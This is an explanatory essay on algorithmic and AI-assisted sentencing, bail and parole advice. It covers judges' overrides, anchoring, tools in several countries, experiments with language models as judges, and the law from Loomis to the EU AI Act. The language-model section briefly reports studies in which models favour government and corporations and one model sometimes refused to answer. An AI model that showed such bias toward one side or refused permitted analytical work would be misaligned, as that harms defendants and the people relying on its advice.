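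Ho also reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when judges accepted a recommendation for leniency, compared with 26% when judges rejected it and chose incarceration, and concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending. The comparison cannot support that conclusion because judges did not choose at random whom to incarcerate. They may have rejected the advice for people who looked dangerous in ways the score missed, in which case the gap is evidence that judges could recognize some of the higher-risk offenders.

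Ho's findings on race point in the same direction as those for the judges who responded most. When the score recommended an alternative to custody, judges declined it more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms were about a month longer. Albright (2023) found a similar pattern in bail, where recommendations for leniency widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A tool that gives two people the same recommendation can still increase inequality if judges accept it more readily for one of them.

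### Which judges gain by overriding?

An override rate doesn't show whether a judge is using her discretion well. Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 20 of 100 cases, and two judges each override it 20% of the time. The first overrides only the bad advice and makes no mistakes. The second overrides good advice 20 times and follows all the bad advice, so she makes 40 mistakes.

In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, a tenth of judges matched or beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and their decisions show what good discretion consists of. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker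 judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address barely predicted whether someone would cause trouble.

Both groups looked beyond the algorithm's data. In the notation used for Cole's case, the better judges found U, while the weaker ones found ε. The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and a court should be cautious about basing a training programme on their habits.

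The results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where judges made fewer errors than the tool, but the two studies involve different courts and algorithms. Dane County's tool also recommended cash bail far more often than the judges thought necessary. Judges can improve on a tool more easily by overriding advice that is too harsh than by finding the few mistakes in advice that is usually sound.

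### Advice that nobody uses

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) found that Pennsylvania's criminal court judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing instrument, the one that would put the note "Additional Information Recommended" on the form in Cole's case. She describes their behavior as professional resistance and argues that personal distrust of the tool cannot explain it.

One plausible reason is that the note doesn't show whether the risk is high or low, so a judge cannot follow it as she could follow "Grant" or "Refuse". Ordering a report also means more work and probably a delay.

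In Virginia, judges used the advice at first and then lost interest. The difference in sentences between people just above and just below the cut-off was largest in the score's first two years, then shrank, and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of recommended offenders who avoided custody fell gradually from 45–50% to 35–40% by 2017. The effect of the early training may have faded, or judges may have tried the score and not found it useful. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on experience.

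The same judges stayed within the state's sentencing guidelines about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a range is easier to comply with than a recommendation to keep someone out of jail, and judges might often have chosen a sentence within the range anyway. But judges also had more reason to follow the guidelines. A judge who left the range had to justify it in writing, and from 2009 the legislature formally considered compliance when deciding whether to reappoint judges. A judge who disregarded a recommendation to keep someone out of jail didn't have to explain why, since the ordinary guideline sentence still counted as compliance. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring about a reform unless judges face some consequence for departing from them.

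### Is there automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should reassure critics who fear that judges will defer to algorithms, because judges often override the tools and, in Virginia, relied on them less over time. That pattern doesn't look like wholesale deference. They also describe a review of 22 observational studies that found modest falls in incarceration and reoffending after courts and agencies adopted risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

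Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, which is narrower than general deference. A judge could override the tool in every case that interests her and accept its advice without scrutiny in the rest. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether, when the advice was wrong, judges who saw it made more mistakes than judges who did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried something similar and found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation made judges better or worse at overriding it correctly. So few decisions changed that the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

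Laboratory experiments can control the advice more tightly, although most use members of the public. In one experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019, cited in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi), people changed their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure understates the advice's influence, because people who already agreed with it had nothing to change. In another, Green and Chen (2019) found that people with access to an algorithm's predictions forecast more accurately than people without it, but considerably less accurately than the algorithm alone. Like most of the bail judges, they used some of the algorithm's help but lost some of its accuracy.

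Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment in which Skeem and colleagues asked practising judges to sentence offenders in written cases. Adding risk information widened the difference between the judges' treatment of richer and poorer offenders, possibly because it brought stereotypes about poverty to mind. An average across all the offenders could have hidden this effect too.

*Anchoring*, in which a number pulls a later estimate towards it even when the number is irrelevant or wrong, may matter more for sentences than for bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to it. Dane County's judges chose between cash and a signature, and Virginia's saw a ticked or unticked box, but a judge choosing a term of months has far more room to move towards a suggested number. If Cole's judge is leaning towards thirty months and the screen shows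 a median of fourteen, she might settle on twenty-two without deciding to follow or override the advice. A count of overrides would show only that she had departed from the median, not that seeing it had taken eight months off Cole's sentence.

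## Which courts use machine-made sentencing advice?

Many real judges can already look up a figure like the median of fourteen months that Cole's judge sees on an imaginary screen. Others receive a recommended sentence. Louisiana has gone furthest, and its parole board can no longer release anyone a program rates above low risk.

### Graphs of past sentences in New South Wales

Judges in the Australian state of New South Wales can consult a database of past sentences before choosing a penalty. They look up the section of the statute the offender broke and see the pattern of penalties courts have imposed for it. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Judicial Information Research System (JIRS)*, they can narrow the results by characteristics of the case, then open a table of individual cases with links to the judgments where available.

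The links supply some of what a statistic leaves out. A graph might show Cole's judge that few burglars get thirty months, but she has to read the judgments to learn what those few had done. Each fact she adds to narrow the search leaves fewer cases, the same drawback Copus's appeal judge faced.

The database doesn't recommend sentences, so it doesn't require judges to explain why they depart from the usual pattern. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Research and sentencing* describes the aim as a consistent approach "without interfering with judicial independence".

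Lawyers can subscribe too, so both sides can cite the same figures. Lagonsin (2026), in *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers*, describes a commercial tool, launched in November 2026, that comes closer to giving advice than these figures do. It finds comparable Australian cases and drafts submissions on sentence. A judge who doesn't have the tool may therefore still receive its selection of cases through a barrister. The company presents the tool's sentence range as context, not a prediction, but the advice the tool drafts for lawyers includes the sentence to expect. The tool draws partly on appeals, which probably include a disproportionate number of unusual sentences.

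### Averages for US federal judges

Since 2021, American federal judges have had a similar service, the Judiciary Sentencing Information platform (JSIN). The judge picks one cell of the federal guideline table. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information*, the platform then finds everyone sentenced over the last five fiscal years under the same main guideline, with the same offence level and criminal history category. It shows how their sentences compared with the guideline range, what share went to prison, and the average and median prison term. If fewer than three people in the cell went to prison, it shows nothing. This threshold is low, because adding a fourth sentence could greatly change a median of three.

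The commission tells judges to work out the guideline range before considering the average or the median. It recommends neither figure and takes no position on how much weight a judge should give them.

When the platform appeared, the law firm Carlton Fields objected in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed* that the platform's averages covered only prison sentences. If four of ten people in a category get probation and the others get 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 months in prison, the average and median prison terms are both 15 months. With probation counted as zero, the average falls to 9 months and the median to 11. The platform now has a filter that adds figures that include probation, but it still shows the prison-only figures by default. Those suit a judge who has already decided on prison, but a judge who is still deciding could easily mistake 15 months for the normal outcome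 unless she also notices that four of the ten people got probation.

A randomised trial may eventually show whether such figures change sentences. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Studies Use of Online Tool in Presentence Reports* (2023) lists 31 federal districts where probation officers put JSIN data into every pre-sentence report for two years from March 2023. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm, chose these districts and the comparison districts at random. Judges in the comparison districts could still look the figures up, so the trial tests the effect of including them in the report. The two years ended in March 2025, but the center does not appear to have published any results.

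### Recommended sentences in Malaysia

In February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, sentenced offenders with the help of a program that recommends a sentence. The judiciary had developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a technology company in the neighbouring state.

The pilot covered drug possession and rape. Disruptive Tech Asia, a technology news site, reported that the pilot used cases registered in Sabah and Sarawak between 2014 and 2019. For drug possession, the inputs included the offender's age and the type and weight of the drug. For rape, they included the victim's age and whether the offender had hurt her. The analysis takes a few minutes, and the recommendation does not bind the court, as the senior judge Abang Iskandar explained in GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing with the help*.

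The courts also planned to use the program to tell defendants and their lawyers what sentence to expect on a guilty plea. The program would then influence the case before the magistrate decides anything. A defendant who pleads guilty expecting ten months will feel cheated by twelve, which may make the magistrate less willing to depart from the program's recommendation.

In July 2021, Malaysia announced that it would introduce the system in stages in the lower courts of the mainland peninsula. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026), magistrates there enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and the quantity of any drugs, and receive a recommended sentencing range. The recommendations are based on sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, across the South China Sea from the peninsula. If courts in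 those states treated foreigners or the unemployed more harshly, a model that includes nationality and occupation can recommend harsher sentences for the same groups.

Three reported cases show what magistrates did with the advice:

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
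| *Adrian Kheung* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of RM 800–1,000 | Fine of RM 1,800 | None reported |
| *Sukerdi* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

In *Denis*, the magistrate added two months to deter others. In *Sukerdi*, the offender had seven times as much of the drug, yet the program recommended the same term. Differences in age or record may explain this, but the result deserves an explanation. The High Court upheld the sentence, finding that the magistrate had considered all relevant factors.

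Reported cases do not reliably show how often magistrates depart from the recommendation, because ordinary cases are seldom reported. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, reportedly found that courts in the pilot had followed the recommendation in only about a third of cases. That figure would not show how much the advice mattered, since the recommendation may have influenced magistrates who departed from it.

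The defence lawyer Hamid Ismail objected after a court used the program to sentence his client for minor drug possession. He told MalaysiaNow (2022) that the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for AI in court, that there had been no proper consultation, and that he thought the practice unconstitutional. As of July 2026, Malaysia still had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the magistrates who use it, though the government was preparing a general law on AI.

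### Warnings about unusual sentences in China

Chinese courts use software that can affect sentencing by suggesting similar cases to judges. Since July 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, for example when no clear rule applies or when a case is going to their court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. Outside China, these tools are less well known than the courts' avatars, such as the judge designed by computer scientists that Chesterman (2022) describes.

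Some provincial courts, including those of Jiangsu, have also introduced programs that compare a judge's proposed ruling with rulings in similar cases and give a warning if it differs greatly. Supervisors can use the warnings to decide which cases to examine.

This resembles the review that Laqueur and Copus propose, except that theirs would send surprising decisions to a higher court or panel. A warning that goes to a judge's superiors, who may influence her career, puts more pressure on her to choose the usual sentence from the start. No public figures seem to exist on how often Chinese judges change a sentence after a warning, and it is unclear how many of the provincial programs are still running.

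### Louisiana's risk score

Louisiana cancelled Calvin Alexander's parole hearing in 2024 after a risk model called TIGER rated him a moderate risk, ProPublica reported with the local newsroom Verite News. Alexander was seventy, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a twenty-year sentence for drug offences, had a clean disciplinary record, and had taken anger management classes and learned a trade.

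Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER about a decade ago to decide which prisoners most needed counselling or training. It appears to use logistic regression, based on LSU's description of the project. Most of its inputs, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, are fixed by the time someone reaches prison, and none reflect what a prisoner has done to reform.

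From 2018, the parole board saw the score and could disagree with it. In 2021 it considered Alonzo Allen for parole. He had the same score as Alexander and a similar record. The warden praised his efforts to overcome his addiction, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was driving a truck and had not broken the terms of his parole. The board had been able to consider evidence that the model lacked, though Allen's success does not prove the rating wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend.

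Since 1 August 2024, Louisiana's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) has allowed the state's parole board to grant parole only to prisoners whom a risk model rates as low risk. They must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, completed the required programmes, and won the vote of every board member who hears the case. The board can still refuse parole to low-risk prisoners, so it keeps its authority to decide only in their cases. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses a risk score to rule out parole automatically.

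Bex and Prakken conceded that always following a model might reduce mistakes, but Louisiana's rule binds the board only when the score labels someone dangerous. The board can therefore correct a score that wrongly labels someone safe, but not one that wrongly labels someone dangerous. Legislators have in effect decided to accept any number of needless refusals to avoid releasing someone the score labels dangerous.

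In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the parole board held 1,785 hearings and released 858 people. In the next two years it held 714 hearings and released 185, according to a ProPublica analysis. At the old grant rate of 48%, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases, so roughly three-quarters of the drop in releases came from holding fewer hearings and the rest from granting parole less often.

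The drop in hearings had other causes besides the score. The new law also requires prisoners to keep a clean record for longer, and reforms in 2017 had brought a surge of releases that later ended. The board confirmed that between August and mid-December 2024 it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk ratings. That count excludes prisoners who didn't apply because they already knew their rating.

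The rule was still in force in May 2026, according to ProPublica's *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*. It will affect fewer and fewer people, because the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed from August 2024 onwards. Several legal scholars think that applying the rule to older offences may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime.

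### Asking a language model

For all these systems, an analyst could in principle list the cases behind the advice, such as the past rulings behind a Malaysian recommendation or the released prisoners behind a TIGER score. A language model such as ChatGPT has instead learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. If Cole's judge asks one for a suitable sentence, its answer may draw on appeal judgments, newspaper reports of shocking crimes and courtroom novels, in proportions that nobody can state. Because the answer does not come from a defined set of 400 burglaries, the judge cannot ask what percentile thirty months would be. A court could give the model a set of similar cases, but nobody would have specified how the model combines them.

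The wording of the question can also affect the advice. "Cole broke into a family's home" and "Cole entered an empty house" describe the same burglary. A fitted model receives the same entry either way, while a language model may respond to the difference, which is a weakness if the prosecutor writes the summary. This sensitivity to text is also a language model's main appeal, because it can take in material that checklists leave out, such as a letter of apology or a psychologist's report.

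A language model also produces fluent explanations in legal terms. Bex and Prakken said that such an explanation makes a prediction useful to a judge, but it may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The legal scholar Eric Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. A judge can still assess the argument on its merits, as she would a barrister's, but she cannot assume that it reflects why the model suggested fourteen months rather than twenty.

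### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o an exercise that 31 US federal judges had already done. The exercise was an appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model decide more like a judge. They concluded that it was a "formalist", meaning that it applied the legal rules and ignored everything else. Only about eight of the 31 judges decided each of the four versions of the case, so the judges' results are less certain than the model's.

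Posner's lecture described a later experiment on the technical question of which state's or country's law governs a dispute. The AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. Posner still doubted that this made the models good judges, because law students also apply rules strictly and few people would want a law student to decide their case.

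These results are hard to apply to sentencing. In an appeal on a point of law, the defendant's charm should not matter, so the judges look worse than the model in the first experiment. At sentencing, much of what makes people sympathetic, such as youth, remorse or a violent childhood, can lawfully reduce the penalty. A formalist model might give those facts exactly the weight the law allows, or it might undervalue them, because under sentencing law a judge often should consider them but decides how much weight to give them. The experiment used an appeal, so it did not test how a model would weigh these facts at sentencing.

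### Do the models agree with one another?

If every language model gave the same advice, courts could use any of them to reduce variation between judges. Studies conflict on whether models agree. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models on legal questions, even across different model families, settings and prompts. But *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, written for Vanderbilt Law School, asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer when the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

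The two findings may be compatible. Models seem to agree about what words mean or what most people would think, but they can disagree completely when the answer depends on a value, such as whether keeping a promise matters apart from the money involved. Sentencing often depends on values. Clancy and colleagues found that federal judges disagreed about whether to deter or rehabilitate the same young bank robber, and a court that buys a language model may be choosing a side in that argument without knowing it. If the model is consistent, that choice would apply to every defendant in that court.

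Agreement among models is also no help if they share a bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally followed the human answers but varied less, and they tended to favour the government and corporations. The government prosecutes criminal cases, so a similar bias in sentencing would be serious, but the study did not test sentencing.

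*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (March 2026) reported on two biases that could affect a judge. The language models were less prone than people to the *halo effect*, in which one good quality, such as a prestigious job, improves the impression of a person's other qualities. They were more prone than people to regard someone as especially virtuous for being a victim. Results differed considerably between models and also between runs of the same model, which amounts to occasion noise. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready to assist judges.

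Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reach the same conclusion about using language models to interpret statutes and contracts. The models studied were not the best available by late 2026. Newer ones may make fewer errors and give steadier answers, but there do not yet seem to be any published sentencing experiments with them. Courts may not use the newest models anyway. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how easily legal argument sways 20 model set-ups acting as judges. It includes models with downloadable weights because users of legal decision tools are likely to prefer them for security. A result for the strongest commercial model may therefore be a poor guide to how a model on a court's own server would perform.

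### Three chatbots and 150 parole cases

The experiment closest to parole is a pilot reported in *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (published online January 2026). It compared recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences.

A comparison of this kind measures how well the chatbots match the board's decisions, not how well they forecast reoffending. High agreement can mean little if the board refuses most prisoners, because a program that always answers "refuse" would then usually match it. With only 150 cases, if a chatbot agreed with the board in half of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and wider within each type of offence. A chatbot's name also does not reliably identify the model researchers tested, since the company can replace that model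 within months.

### An AI clerk in Los Angeles

Judges also use language models for work that comes before a decision. Surveys mentioned in Posner's lecture suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way. In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing a tool from the company Learned Hand, which uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders. The news organisation CalMatters obtained the contract and reported in May that the contract, worth about $314,000, includes a roadmap for testing the tool in the criminal division.

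The tool does not recommend sentences, but the contract allows the court to use it on motions to suppress evidence and on requests for relief from people already convicted. It would also permit use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Two judges told CalMatters that the heads of the criminal branch had raised this possibility at a lunch. One of them said the tool might draft tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward. The court says no such use has begun, and its executive officer and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, denied any plan for it.

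One of those judges worried that colleagues would take the draft as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis". This is anchoring again, but to a page of argument instead of a number. A draft may be harder to set aside than a median, because a judge who disagrees with it has to write her own order instead of just signing. Klapper argues that a machine's bias is at least easier to test than a person's. That is fair in principle, but the company had not published the results of its own tests for bias and accuracy.

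The court said in May that it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, and that it was months, if not years, from putting such a tool into use. Starting with old motions is sensible because a bad draft can't harm anyone, but these tests can't show how a judge would respond to a draft in a case she still has to decide. The contract also allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether the people involved know about the testing. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge who changed a few sentences of a draft order would not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

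## What does the law require of a judge who takes the advice?

Few legal systems forbid a judge to look at a risk score or a median sentence. Most rules govern what she must do after seeing it and how much the defendant may find out about it. In the leading American case, the defendant could see his score but could not learn how a company had calculated it.

### Eric Loomis's bar chart

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the judge could still count them against him at sentencing, according to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

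The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, which Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. A bar chart rated Loomis's risk of offending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently from one to ten, and all three scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in choosing the sentence.

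The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk scores. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

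Loomis argued, among other things, that a court must base a sentence on accurate information, which the defendant needs a chance to check. Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had turned his history into a score. The court replied that Loomis had received the same report as the judge and could have pointed out any mistakes in it. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including how many times the police had arrested him (twelve).

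Checking the answers catches only some errors. In the simple risk model described earlier, Cole's risk was 40% because being under thirty added 0.6 to his total and a recent conviction added 0.5. If the conviction belonged to another man, removing it would cut the risk to 29%. If instead the conviction is his, but the developer estimated the weight for youth from a national sample and the right figure for his state is 0.2, his risk should be 31%. The wrong weight therefore raises his estimated risk almost as much as the false conviction would. A defendant in Loomis's position could have found the false conviction but not the wrong weight.

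Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individualized sentence, because the tool describes groups. The court accepted that COMPAS can identify a high-risk group but not a high-risk person, and that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But it reasoned that the score gave the judge fuller information when used as one consideration among several.

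His last objection was that COMPAS takes sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree on how it did so. Loomis thought the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. Loomis had not raised a separate equal protection claim, so the court did not decide whether equal protection allows one man to be treated worse because of an accurate generalisation about men.

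### May a score decide a close case?

In July 2016 the court let the sentence stand, with no dissents. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. Wisconsin judges may therefore consider COMPAS, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

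Yet the court approved using a low score to divert someone from prison to another penalty, which is hard to reconcile with these limits. If ten people face prison and a judge diverts the four with the lowest scores, the scores have also helped determine which six go to prison. Virginia's leniency-only score probably had a similar effect.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that judges may *consider* the score but not *rely* on it. The distinction fails in a close case. Suppose a judge finds the reasons for probation and for prison evenly balanced, then reads a high score. If she chooses prison because of the score, it has determined whether the offender goes to prison, which the ruling forbids. If she may not do that, she has no use for the score in the cases where it could matter most. The ruling makes better sense for smaller choices,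 such as how often someone on probation must report or take a drug test. Indiana's highest court drew a similar line in 2010, when it held that scores could shape how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length.

The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. Loomis's judge cited his criminal history and his record under supervision, but the COMPAS questions covered both, so the score partly repeated facts the judge had already counted.

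At a later hearing, the judge said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. He may have been right, but a judge cannot easily tell how much a score influenced him, especially after sentencing. Any judge who wants a sentence upheld on appeal now has a good reason to say the same.

### Warnings without the formula

The court also ordered a written notice for every pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores. Besides the limits on using the scores, the notice had to tell the judge that:

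- Northpointe had kept secret how the tool weighs facts and calculates scores;
- the scores pick out groups at high risk, not individuals;
- some studies had questioned whether the tool rates too many people from minorities as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe had designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

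The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. But a judge who reads them still doesn't know how much weight to give an 8 out of 10. If the tool overstates the risk that Black defendants will reoffend, she needs to know by how much. The warnings are also the same in every report, so they can't help her tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* made a similar criticism in 2017. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman 2016) argued that the court had failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

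The justices had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which takes more thought than reading a standard notice.

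Publishing the formula would help a defendant challenge a particular weight, but it would not show whether the scores are accurate for people like him. To find that out, someone has to compare scores with later arrests or convictions, as ProPublica did for COMPAS in Florida without access to the formula. Wisconsin had no such study of its own, and the court responded by adding a warning. Two years later, Canada's highest court decided that the prison service had broken the law because of a similar lack of evidence.

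### A tool nobody had tested on Indigenous prisoners

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk, arguing that no research showed they worked for Indigenous people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018). The five included Static-99, the tool for sexual offenders. Matychuk, in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, notes that the tools' results can affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and escorted leave.

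A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges held that the service had broken this duty. Law Times reports that their reasoning depended on treating the results of the service's assessment tools as "information" under the statute. The service therefore had to record Ewert's past correctly and also check that the scores meant the same thing for Indigenous prisoners as for others. According to the Court's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

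Ewert won a declaration that the prison service had broken the statute, but the declaration did not entitle him to release. His constitutional claims failed, partly because nobody had shown that the tools overstated his risk.

The difference from Wisconsin therefore owes more to the Canadian statute than to how the two courts read their constitutions. Both men lost their constitutional arguments, but where research was missing, the statute put the burden on the authority that used the tool, while in Wisconsin the defendant had to accept the uncertainty. The Canadian duty binds the prison service, not a sentencing judge, and the service could keep using tools it had tested properly, even if prisoners still found them hard to understand.

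### Which tools count as high-risk in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by their intended purpose. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on others that it classes as *high-risk*. Risk models and decision models can both count as high-risk, but under different headings.

The EU AI Act classes risk models under law enforcement. The draft examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* include tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts, prisons, and probation officers whose assessments inform parole decisions. The Act bans predictions of crime based only on a person's profile or personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this ban does not apply to a tool that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. A conviction is such a fact, so a European court could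 lawfully receive a reoffending score for someone like Cole.

Decision models come under the heading "administration of justice", which covers systems meant to help a court interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. Under the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a program that finds similar cases and suggests a ruling based on their outcomes is high-risk, but a keyword search of past rulings is not. Malaysia's sentencing program would therefore probably be high-risk if it were used in Europe. The New South Wales database might not be, because the judge chooses the filters and draws her own conclusions.

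A developer cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that classification depends only on the system's intended purpose. A developer also cannot avoid the class by splitting a program into parts that look harmless if their combined output influences the decision.

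Tools made for lawyers fall outside the heading on justice because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court. A court's own program that shows the judge a predicted sentence of fourteen months is high-risk, but the rule does not apply if a barrister reads out the same figure from the barrister's own program. The figure can influence the judge just as much in either case, but the distinction makes some sense because the prosecutor can answer the barrister in open court, whereas nobody else might know what the judge saw on her screen.

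Article 6(3) of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, also exempts some tools that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that detect deviations from earlier patterns of decisions. The list of surprising parole rulings that Laqueur and Copus propose might qualify as a review of past decisions, because the board would rule before anyone saw the prediction. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a model that predicts a ruling from a prisoner's age, record and conduct may well do so.

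### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2030

Under Recital 61 of the Act, AI may support a judge's decision-making, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself, so a defendant has to look for one in the articles.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

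Article 86 lets someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A defendant might learn that a high reoffending score had counted against probation. This is more than Wisconsin guarantees, but it is doubtful that he could also demand the system's formula.

Most of these duties do not bind European courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems described here. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

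The Act will generally apply to a system already in use on the new date only if the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A court that installs a risk model in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting the new requirements.

The European Union did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A defendant who asked for an explanation before then might find that no system legally counted as high-risk.

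### Bans and looser rules

France has restricted this kind of advice since 1978. Article 47 of its data protection law now bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This seems to rule out basing a sentence on a reoffending score. It is less clear that it rules out using a table of sentences for similar burglaries, which describes past decisions rather than the offender. The word "based" raises the same difficulty as "rely" in Wisconsin, because a judge may see a score and then give other reasons.

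Brazil's rule is more explicit. In March 2025 the National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, barred them from supporting a ruling with AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. Courts may still use AI for other work, including drafting, but a human must be able to review the results.

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India went further, adopting a policy that forbids judges in the state's lower courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. This would rule out using recommended sentences as well as risk scores.

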